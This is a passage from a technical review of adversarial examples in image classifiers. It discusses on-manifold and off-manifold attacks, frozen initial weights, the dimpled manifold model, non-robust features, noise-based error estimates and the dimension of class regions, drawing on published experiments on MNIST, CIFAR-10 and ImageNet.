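| MNIST | ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | on pixel-space attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | on latent-space attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | on pixel-space attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | on latent-space attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
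| ImageNet | ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | on pixel-space attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | on latent-space attacks | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |

Xiao and colleagues claim that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For ordinary networks, their table supports this only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two percentage points. Latent-space attacks succeeded much more often against networks trained on pixel-space attacks. Training against one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other, so the two kinds exploit different weaknesses.

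The sizes of the attacks are hard to compare because Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limit by looking at the quality of the generated images, which they admit can be far from the originals. In a second experiment, they therefore gave every attack the same length limit and restricted its direction. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ranked 3,072 directions by how much the photographs vary along them. An attack confined to the top 500 directions reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the bottom 500 and 5.27% for an attack that could use any direction.

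Xiao and colleagues use the term "on-manifold" loosely when they apply it to attacks along the top directions. Five hundred dimensions are more than five times the highest published estimate of the manifold's dimension for CIFAR-10. The directions are also straight, whereas the manifold is curved. For example, moving a photograph of a horse halfway towards another gives a double exposure rather than a photograph of a third horse. The experiment shows that a network is more sensitive to patterns in which photographs vary a lot than to those in which they hardly vary, but it doesn't show whether a camera would ever produce the misclassified images.

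Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. Its outputs form a surface made of flat pieces, so the surface has definite tangent directions at each image. The researchers split the changes made by pixel-space attacks into parts along and across this surface. In their examples, the part across the surface was nearly enough on its own to change the network's answer, while the part along it had hardly any effect.

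When they confined the attack to the tangent directions, it needed much larger changes, and these were meaningful to a viewer. To change the network's answer from "aeroplane" to "bird", the attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. An on-manifold attack like this comes close to changing the true class, and if it goes far enough, a network that answers "bird" is correct.

### How far the results conflict

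Under a latent-space attack, accuracy was 94.8% on Squiggles and 3.41% on CIFAR-10. The attack on the spheres found errors where random testing had found none. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the experiments.

The spheres are unusual manifolds because they have 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, which leaves only one direction off the manifold, and their points are spread evenly. Images have far more directions off the manifold than along it. If the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is below 100, its photographs are more like the lower-dimensional spheres, on which the attack found no adversarial examples. But the estimates of intrinsic dimension are probably low, and photographs are not spread evenly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

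Test error accounts for some of the gap between Squiggles and photographs. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.2% of clean images and the ImageNet network 25.3%, compared with 1.25% on Squiggles. Given the relationship that Stutz and colleagues found, latent-space attacks should succeed more often on the less accurate networks. That relationship has limits, because attacks still succeeded on the spheres, where test error was too low to measure.

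The quality of the generator probably matters as much. Kindermans and Staats could generate any curve exactly and compute its true label, whereas Xiao and colleagues had to rely on a learned generator. If that generator produces a smeared horse that no camera would produce, and the network classifies it as a deer, the experiment still records an on-manifold error. The search makes this problem worse because it looks for images the network misclassifies, and flawed images are likely to be among them.

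The papers also differ in how they treat the boundary between classes. Stutz and colleagues and Gilmer and colleagues assumed that each class lies on a separate manifold. Kindermans and Staats object that even a handwritten 1 and 7 can be indistinguishable. In Squiggles the classes meet, so an on-manifold error can be a close call, whereas the classes on the spheres are always 0.3 apart, so no error there can be explained that way.

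The experiments with exact generators all show that a network can be accurate on the manifold and very inaccurate under attack a short distance away. This matters for the violation fraction because it makes errors in a local box poor evidence of errors on real images. The experiments do not support the claim that a well-trained network has no errors on the manifold.

### Attacks that try to stay near the manifold

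More recent work uses the manifold to make attacks carry over from one network to another. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters an image to mislead a network they have, then tries the altered image on one they cannot inspect. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that pixel-space attacks transfer badly because they drift off the manifold, where networks behave differently from one another. Before each step, their method passes the altered image through an operator meant to bring it back towards the manifold. It also learns a starting point for the attack from slightly varied copies of the attacker's network.

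They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of at most 0.03 per pixel value. The attacker's network was a ResNet-50, and the targets were twelve other networks. Across sixteen combinations of existing attack methods, the average success rate rose from 22.52% to 39.28%.

The method is less closely tied to the manifold than the paper's title suggests. By default, the operator only resizes the image, which removes fine detail. This cannot guarantee a natural image, because static is still static after resizing. The method also applies the operator only while it computes the attack. The final image is the original photograph plus the accumulated change, and the method does not check whether that image is on the manifold.

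Plain PGD succeeded in 15.24% of cases. Adding only the operator raised this to 20.21%, adding only the learned starting point raised it to 20.04%, and adding both raised it to 28.59%. Liu and colleagues also replaced resizing with diffusion models, which are intended to describe natural images more accurately, and some of these raised success by a further four or five percentage points.

These results fit the idea that networks differ more in their off-manifold errors than in their response to coarse, visible features. The earlier tests on static, in which two CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on every noise image, also fit this idea. But in the supplementary experiments of Stutz and colleagues, latent-space attacks also became much less successful when tested on networks other than the one they were made for. Staying on a learned manifold was not enough for networks to share the same errors.

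### No direct test for natural images

Nobody can check directly whether an altered photograph is still on the manifold. The manifold would have to contain every image that the data-producing process could yield, and researchers have only a sample of those images. An image missing from the sample may be unnatural, or it may be one that nobody has taken yet.

Kindermans and Staats give lenses and compression as examples. Lenses distort a scene in different ways, and file formats leave their own traces, so a faint pattern could be off-manifold for one camera and ordinary for another.

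The available substitutes all depend on a model. A learned generator can produce unnatural images and fail to produce natural ones. A patch of nearest neighbours depends on how many neighbours one chooses and how far away they are. A learned density gives every image some probability, so someone has to choose the cutoff for natural images. "Off-manifold" therefore has an exact meaning for letters, squiggles and spheres with known generators, but for a photograph it means that the image does not fit a particular model of photographs.

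## Why training leaves behaviour off the manifold undetermined

The corner pixels of the MNIST digits are black in every image. A network that takes all 784 pixels as input has weights for these pixels, but training leaves them at their random starting values, because each update to a weight is proportional to its input, which is always 0. These weights don't affect the network's answers for digits, but they do affect its answers for images with light corner pixels, which include nearly every uniform draw from the box.

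### The frozen component

The same thing can happen in directions that combine many pixels. Take a network with one hidden layer of *h* ReLU units,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x),$$

which chooses between two classes by the sign of *N*(*x*). Gradient descent changes the weight vector $w_i$ by a multiple of

$$\sum_j c_j\,u_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot x_j>0]\;x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is a training image, $c_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for that image, and the bracket is 1 if the unit is active on the image and 0 otherwise. Everything in front of $x_j$ is a number, so the change is a weighted sum of training images. If all the images lie in a linear subspace, every change lies in it too, so the component of $w_i$ at right angles to the subspace keeps its initial value.

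This frozen component also has no effect on the outputs for training images, so the course of training doesn't depend on it. At the end it is still an ordinary random draw. The argument holds for the first layer of any fully connected network, whatever the loss. (Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately, can break it unless the frozen directions are single pixels.)

### How much the leftover weights matter

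Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate the effect for networks of this form. The first-layer weights start as independent normal numbers with variance 1/*d*. The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt h$, and only the first layer trains. Let *g* = *d* − *m* be the number of normal directions and *k* the number of units active on an image *x* in the subspace. The slope of the output in the normal directions is the sum of the active units' frozen components, weighted by $u_i$, so its length is typically

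$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{h}\cdot\frac{g}{d}} .$$

For a CIFAR-10-sized image, with 20 intrinsic dimensions and half of the units active, this is about 0.70. Melamed and colleagues prove that it is almost certainly at least 0.50.

A steep slope does not guarantee an error nearby, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Their second theorem therefore constructs a harmful direction. It adds up the frozen components of all units with negative output weights and subtracts those of all units with positive ones. In high dimensions the frozen components of different units are nearly at right angles to each other, so a step in this direction raises the input of every negative unit and lowers that of every positive unit. A positive output falls and eventually changes sign, while a step the other way flips a negative output. With high probability, the change needed is no longer than

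$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{h}{k'}\sqrt{\frac dg},$$

where *k′* counts the active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to *N*(*x*). Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every image.

The theorem requires $g\ge 32(h-1)\log(h^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units when there are 3,052 normal directions. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof, not of the effect. The constant is also large. If *k′* is a quarter of the units and the output is 1, the bound is about 45, and no image in the box is longer than 55. The result is informative only as *d* grows, because the length of an image grows like $\sqrt d$ while the outputs of trained networks grow much more slowly. Judging by the slope of 0.70, a change of length 1.4 might be enough in practice.

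Smaller initial weights reduce the normal slope in proportion. A penalty on the squared weights also reduces it, since every training step multiplies the frozen component by 1 − *s*λ, where *s* is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. With *s* = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, the component halves about every 3,500 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. The smaller weights moved the decision boundary further from the data in the normal directions but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

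### Same answers on the data, different violation fractions

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) derives the frozen weight for linear regression, where the effect on volume is easiest to see. Suppose the data lie along the bottom edge of the unit square, where *y* = 0, and the correct output is *x*. Gradient descent on the model *ax* + *cy* brings *a* to 1 and leaves *c* at its initial value. If the property forbids negative outputs, the data violation rate is 0 for every *c*. The violation fraction is |*c*|/2 when *c* is between −1 and 0, and 0 when *c* is positive. Three models that start with *c* = −1, −0.2 and 0.2 therefore give identical outputs on the data after training, but the first violates the property in half of the square, the second violates it in a tenth, and the third doesn't violate it anywhere in the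 square.

The violation fraction becomes more extreme when there are thousands of leftover weights. Suppose a linear model has 3,052 of them, each initialised with variance 1/3,072. Across inputs drawn uniformly from the box, their total contribution to the output has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The mean of that contribution depends on the initial weights and has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across initialisations. If the learned part of the output is positive but small by comparison, about a third of initialisations give a violation fraction below 5% or above 95%.

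The leftover weights matter much less in a local box. With a normal slope of 0.70, uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value moves the output by only about 0.013, because the noise rarely lines up with the slope. An attack that follows the slope within the same limit can move the output by about 1. The local violation fraction therefore depends on initialisation mainly for images whose output is close to zero.

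### Training for longer

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the frozen component matters only because training stops early. With logistic loss, the weights that separate the classes keep growing after the network has classified every training image correctly, while the frozen component stays the same size and so becomes negligible by comparison in the limit. However, the slope of the loss falls exponentially as the outputs grow, so training almost stops well before the frozen component becomes unimportant. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation still matters in practice, but doubt that it is the main cause of off-manifold errors.

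One proposed cause would remain even with unlimited training. In this model, the data form clusters, each roughly a flat *m*-dimensional patch, and every cluster has its own small random shift in all *d* directions. All members of a cluster share the same shift, so it doesn't distinguish them from one another, but it helps identify the cluster and therefore the class. The trained weights combine these shifts, which an attack can exploit without making an image look like the other class.

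Haldar and colleagues prove that the change needed per pixel for such an attack tends to 0 as the gap *g* between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows. The Euclidean length of the whole change levels off, so the change per pixel shrinks only because it is spread over more pixels. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the cluster centres are nearly at right angles to each other. In this account, behaviour in normal directions depends on accidents of the training data, so retraining from a new seed should change the violation fraction less than one would expect from the frozen component.

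Haldar and colleagues widened the gap between the number of pixels and the data's intrinsic dimension, without adding information, by putting grey borders around MNIST digits, for example enlarging the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 34 by 34. Convolutional networks became easier to attack, even when the researchers limited the attack's Euclidean length so that the extra pixels did not allow a larger total change. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs with sides of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed between 21 and 23 and accuracy was about 99%, but vulnerability rose with resolution. Resolution also changes how much of an object each small filter covers, so the border experiment better isolates the effect of the gap.

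### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues' account of the decision boundary doesn't require the data to be exactly flat. They argue that early in training the boundary moves close to the whole data manifold, because misclassified images pull it down where it passes above the manifold and up where it passes below. In a second, slower phase, it develops shallow dimples that put it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. This is easier if the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, since even a shallow dimple then gives a confident answer. The steepness also puts adversarial examples a short distance from the images.

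Both phases were observed directly in toy problems with two and three inputs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, only the average distance from test images to the boundary could be measured. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small at the start.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks along the learned manifold had to go between 3.6 and 6.2 times as far as unrestricted ones, while attacks across it had to go only 1% to 3% further. The weak point of this experiment is the learned manifold. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstruction of a photograph was on average 7.88 away from the original, about 26 times the distance to a typical off-manifold adversarial example (0.305). The tangent directions were therefore taken at a point much further from the photograph than the adversarial examples they are meant to explain.

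The dimpled manifold model seems to conflict with the frozen component, because it requires the slope across the manifold to grow during training. In some of the toy problems, though, the data lie on a plane at height 0.5, which doesn't pass through the origin. Every training point has this same nonzero height, so training can change the weights attached to it, much as it changes a bias. Haldar and colleagues use cluster shifts in a similar way.

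### Predictive features

All these accounts treat adversarial directions as irrelevant to the task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them are useful. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

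$$\mathbb E[y\,\varphi(x)]\ge\rho>0 .$$

A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if that correlation stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Faint textures might be useful but not robustly so. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a network learns these too, and an attacker can then reverse them without visibly changing the image.

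In their main experiment, they slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training image so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the original test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that the visible content consistently matched a wrong class, accuracy was 43.7%.

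Weight components that training leaves at their initial values cannot alone explain why a new network trained on the attacked images classifies unaltered test photographs better than chance. If the attack changed only directions in which real photographs never vary, the new network could learn to recognise the changes, but the test photographs would not contain them and its accuracy would be near chance. Some of the perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images. This also helps to explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both may have learned the same patterns. The untrained components would not explain this transfer, because they are unrelated in networks initialised separately.

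Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary runs just below the cats and just above the other class. The attack pushes the cats down across the boundary and the other images up across it. A second network trained on the moved images and their new labels could learn almost the same boundary, and so classify the original images correctly. However, a flat boundary at the height of the original images would also separate the moved images, and it would classify the originals with only chance accuracy. The explanation works only if the second network first bends its boundary to follow the moved images, which Shamir and colleagues assume from their two-phase picture. They consider the two views compatible, with off-manifold directions serving as the non-robust features, and list the transfer of attacks between networks as an open problem.

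Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes of adversarial examples, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, find evidence of both kinds. They repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels. They then used an attack, first proposed by Nakkiran, that exploits errors specific to one network's weights and doesn't mislead identically designed networks with other seeds. Training on those images gave 11.3% accuracy, about the level of guessing.

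To find out how common seed-specific errors are, Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful attack on a ResNet-50 changed the average output of four copies trained from other seeds. They scaled the result so that 1 is the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. With changes of up to 3/255 per pixel value, 40% of the adversarial examples scored below 0.1, so they hardly affected the copies. At 5/255 the share was 14.5%, and at 8/255 it was 0.2%. The larger box still contains the seed-specific errors found in the smaller one, because it contains all the same points. But the attack follows the steepest slope, which mostly leads to shared features once the attack has enough room. These percentages describe what an attack finds, so they cannot be used as shares of volume.

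### Curved data, convolutions and noise

No collection of photographs lies exactly in a flat subspace of low dimension. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, which leaves 5% for the other 2,856. The network still learns in these remaining directions, but slowly. In linear regression, the time a weight takes to reach its final value is inversely proportional to the variance of the data in its direction. Each of the 2,856 directions has on average about 500 times less variance than each of the 98 directions with the most variance, so its weight takes about 500 times as long.

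Camera noise gives the data some variance in every direction, but that may not be enough to settle the weights. He and colleagues show that if the noise has standard deviation σ and there are *n* training examples, chance correlations between noise and labels leave a fitted weight of order

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt n} .$$

For noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level (σ = 1/255) and 50,000 images, this is about 1, while the initial weights for 3,072 inputs are typically about 0.018. Training to completion would therefore replace a small random weight with a larger accidental one. Only much more data or stronger noise brings the normal slope close to zero. In He and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks needed considerably more data than linear ones.

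Deliberate noise works better. In the Squiggles experiment, training on noisy images removed most off-manifold errors. In Shamir and colleagues' terms, the noise deepens the dimples. It has a drawback on curved manifolds, because adding noise to an image of one class can move it near another part of the surface, where the correct answer is different. Other forms of data augmentation, such as shifting or flipping images, mostly add more natural images and do little to constrain the network in the normal directions. They still seem to affect seed-specific errors. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, rotations and colour changes from training to their seed-specific adversarial examples, the network returned to the original class in about 86% of cases. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the false class 95% of the time.

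Curvature also weakens the frozen component. A direction normal to the manifold at one image may be tangent to it at another, so training on the second image changes the network's response around the first. That change is not guaranteed to be right for the first image. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds and convolutional networks as open problems.

In a convolutional network, the first layer applies the same small filter everywhere. A filter covering 3 by 3 colour pixels has 27 weights, and each update is a weighted sum of image patches. Patches from real photographs vary in all 27 directions, though very unevenly, so no component of the filter stays exactly at its initial value. The network therefore processes static with weights that training has changed throughout, although no training image resembled static.

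Tests with several seeds suggest that initialisation sometimes matters little. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained MNIST networks from five seeds and counted the adversarial directions around individual images. The counts differed less between seeds than between images. That result is compatible with leftover initial weights, which would give slopes of similar size but different direction for each seed. The ten-class network is more relevant to the whole box, because it still labelled nearly all static "bird" after retraining from new starting weights. The training photographs and the network's general design seem to have determined that label far more than the initial weights did.

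## Whether errors on noise predict errors near natural images

Even if training does little to constrain a network's response to pure noise, its errors on unnatural inputs could still help predict errors near photographs. The best evidence for this comes from photographs with random noise added. If the error rate among these noisy copies indicates how far the original photograph is from the nearest error, then a volume of unnatural inputs measures something an attacker could use.

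### The flat-boundary formula

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a photograph and record how often the network errs. Suppose that the network's decision boundary is flat, so that all errors lie beyond a plane. Only the part of the noise at right angles to this plane can carry the image across it, and that part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If μ is the error rate, the distance from the photograph to the nearest error is therefore

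$$\text{distance}=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. In three dimensions, the noise would typically have a length of 0.17, so the error would be further away than a typical noisy image. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the same noise has a length of about 5.54. Random changes of that length cause an error 1% of the time, but an attack can cause one with a change more than 20 times shorter because the whole change is towards the error.

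The formula also implies that the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to be below about $10^{-23}$ for the nearest error to be at least 1 away from a photograph, which would make the photograph safe from smaller attacks. Current error rates are far higher. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise of σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

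### What the isoperimetric theorem bounds

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for error sets of any shape, so it applies to real decision boundaries, which are not flat. If noisy copies of a photograph have an error rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape with the same error rate gives a larger median distance.

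The right-hand side is the same as in the flat formula, so the two results are easy to confuse. The theorem bounds the distance from typical noisy images but implies nothing about the distance from the clean photograph.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network is correct everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of a photograph and wrong everywhere beyond it. With σ = 0.1, the length of the noise varies by only about 0.07 around 5.54, so about 1% of noisy copies land beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. But the photograph is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance given by the flat formula.

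The formula can also fail in the other direction. If the errors form a thin needle whose tip almost touches the photograph, the nearest error is very close, but random noise almost never lands in the needle. The error rate on noise therefore gives the distance to the nearest error only if the boundary is roughly flat, which has to be checked empirically.

### How well the formula fits

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained ordinarily and with noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images were close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, because it may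 miss a closer one. The search also stopped at a distance of 1 from the image.

The fit is looser for individual images. In one CIFAR-10 example with σ = 0.04, the network classified 0.21% of noisy copies as "frog", and PGD found a frog error at a distance of 0.159. The paper gives the predicted distance as 0.081, but the formula gives 0.115 for an error rate of 0.21% and 0.081 for a rate of 2.1%, so either the paper's error rate or its predicted distance is probably a misprint. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda with σ = 0.08, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, PGD found an error at 0.024, which would fit the formula only if the network misclassified about 38% of noisy copies.

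Ford and colleagues also found that training against attacks reduced errors on noise, and that training on noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, much as it did on Squiggles. They also tested several published defences that were later found to work only by depriving attacks of useful gradients. None of these defences reduced errors on noise, so a simple noise test would have revealed the flaw. This is probably the best practical argument for measuring errors on unnatural inputs.

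MNIST is an exception. An adversarially trained digit network resists small changes by treating each pixel as either black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat. Its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Choosing between them by accuracy on noise alone would therefore favour the ordinary network, which is easier to attack.

Errors on noise also poorly predict errors in the conditions in which cameras are used. The table shows accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 test images, which Ford and colleagues took from a standard benchmark. The noise column averages accuracy over five levels of severity, and the other two columns show accuracy at the most severe level.

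| Training | Shot noise | Strong fog | Strong loss of contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| On attacks | 82.8% | 44.2% | 55.3% |
| On noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.8% | 38.0% | 19.4% |

Training on noise made the network much better on noisy images but much worse on foggy ones. Ford and colleagues established a link between off-manifold errors found with random noise and those found with an attack. That link does not extend to every error on realistic images.

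### The local box

A local box uses uniform noise with a fixed limit per pixel value, and attackers usually face the same kind of limit. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* relates the two for boundaries that are flat near the photograph. Let *r* be the radius of the box (written ε in earlier sections), and let *s* be the smallest limit per pixel value at which an attack succeeds. If the boundary faces a typical random direction, a limit of *s* lets an attack move the score about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ times as far as it would if the whole change had a Euclidean length of *s*. Comparing this with the spread that uniform noise produces gives

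$$\text{violation fraction}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{6d}{\pi}}\;\frac{s}{r}\right).$$

For CIFAR-10 the square root is about 77. With a box radius of eight brightness levels, the formula gives these values.

| Smallest successful attack, in brightness levels | Violation fraction |
| --- | --- |
| 0.13 | 10% |
| 0.24 | 1% |
| 0.50 | one in a million |
| 1 | about $5\times10^{-22}$ |
| 4 | below $10^{-318}$ |

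Under these assumptions, finding errors in noise tells us more about the distance to the nearest error than finding none. If 1% of the samples are errors, an attack needs less than a quarter of a brightness level. But if a million samples contain no error, the smallest successful attack could be anywhere from about half a level to more than eight. A method that computed tiny error fractions accurately could narrow this range, since the logarithm of the fraction depends on the distance, but exact counting is far too slow for networks of this size.

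An attack limited to a few random directions can still cause an error with a smaller change than random noise needs. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, near a sufficiently flat boundary, the shortest harmful change within the span of *k* random directions is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long as the shortest one overall, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions, this factor is 5.5 with 100 random directions and 55 with one.

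### The dimension of a class's region

All of this evidence concerns images near photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make a claim about the whole box in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each class, they consider the region of all images that a network assigns to that class with confidence above 0.9. They argue that this region extends in nearly every direction of the box, and that adversarial examples exist because every image is close to such a region.

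To sample a region, they start from a uniform draw and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the class's log-probability fastest. They cut any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the limit, and stop when the confidence passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples with TwoNN and with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their *j*-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

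$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a class region, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. The TwoNN estimate of dimension was at least 500 for the regions and about 20 for the photographs.

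| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio of region | Of photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 |

CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Salvatore and colleagues defined the region for a prompt as all pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 to it. As a control, they used a prompt of random letters, which no picture could depict. Its region had the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. The high dimension therefore does not depend on the prompt's meaning, and measuring it does not distinguish a concept that CLIP has learned from one that it has not.

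### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid to explain why a high dimension would bring a region close to other images. It has *k* dimensions and a random centre in a box of *d* dimensions, and *R* is the root mean square of its semi-axes. The expected squared distance from a uniform draw to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{d-k}{6}+\max\Bigl\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{k}{6}}-R\Bigr\}^2 .$$

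The squared distance between the draw and the centre averages 1/6 per direction. In the *d* − *k* directions at right angles to the ellipsoid, none of this distance is removed. In the other *k* directions, the ellipsoid extends part of the way towards the draw, so its radius is subtracted from the distance.

With semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance in the simulation fell from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 for the full 3,072. The formula gives only 11 for the full 3,072 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is still well beyond an ordinary attack, since changing every value by eight brightness levels gives a squared length of only about 3.

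The formula contains the radius as well as the dimension, and the radius can matter more. The squared distance from a typical draw is about 490 to a full-dimensional ball with a radius of 0.5 and about 509 to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid with the large semi-axes. Raising the dimension from 20 to 3,072 therefore brings a small region hardly any closer.

A region can also have a high dimension and very little volume. A cube with sides of 0.5 has all 3,072 dimensions but fills only $2^{-3072}$ of the box, or about $10^{-925}$. The ten CIFAR-10 regions cannot overlap, because no image can have two classes with a confidence above 0.9, so they cannot all fill "nearly all of image space", as Salvatore and colleagues write of a 3,060-dimensional region. Since many networks give nearly all static the same class, most of the regions are probably tiny.

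A tiny region can still be close to most of the box. If the small cube sits in the middle, a typical uniform draw is only 5.7 from it, compared with 22.6 from another draw. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* gives a general limit as part of a theorem on targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. If a class occupies a volume *V*, then all but a share $e^{-\pi a^2}$ of the box lies within

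$$a+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}$$

of it. With *V* = $10^{-100}$ and *a* = 1, this puts 96% of the box within 9.6 of the class. So volume does limit distance, even when it is far too small to measure by sampling. Like the isoperimetric theorem for Gaussian noise, however, this result concerns typical points of the box, and photographs are not typical points.

### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested their account on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differ in robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly when an attack can change each value by up to 8/255. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension of the class regions fell, and the squared distance from a uniform draw to the sample that the search reached rose from nearly zero to about 600. In the most robust networks, the average participation ratio was about 250 and TwoNN gave about 150. They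 also measured pretrained ImageNet networks from other research groups and found the same pattern.

In the most robust networks, a few samples looked like the right animal. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, and the regions they came from had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. But the regions' main directions of variation matched those of photographs barely better than chance, so a lower dimension did not mean the regions had come to resemble the data manifold.

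The correlation has exceptions. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for its frog region, almost the same as the ordinary network's, though the ordinary network had a robust accuracy of zero. Robust accuracy can therefore improve a great deal before the estimated dimension falls much.

The way Salvatore and colleagues collected the samples may also explain much of the pattern. A million raw uniform draws would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's value of 3,060 is what we would expect if the search barely changed its starting points, and the measured distances suggest that it barely did. When a network responds steeply to noise, the search reaches a confidence of 0.9 after a short distance, and the sample is still nearly pure noise. A robust network responds less steeply, so the search has to change the image more. Dimension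 and distance would then be correlated because both depend on how far the search had to go.

Some of the fall in dimension could come from robust networks' lower confidence rather than their greater robustness. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test photographs a confidence of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. For robust networks, a threshold of 0.9 therefore selects an unusually extreme set of images that excludes most photographs of the class. CLIP's threshold does the same, since natural pictures usually reach a similarity of about 0.3 to such prompts, and white noise about 0.25.

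Adversarial training, the main way of making networks robust, changes slopes, confidence and the shape of the boundary all at once, so comparing trained networks cannot show which change makes them robust. A causal test would reduce the dimension of the regions by some other method and then check whether attacks became harder.

### Replies to the objections

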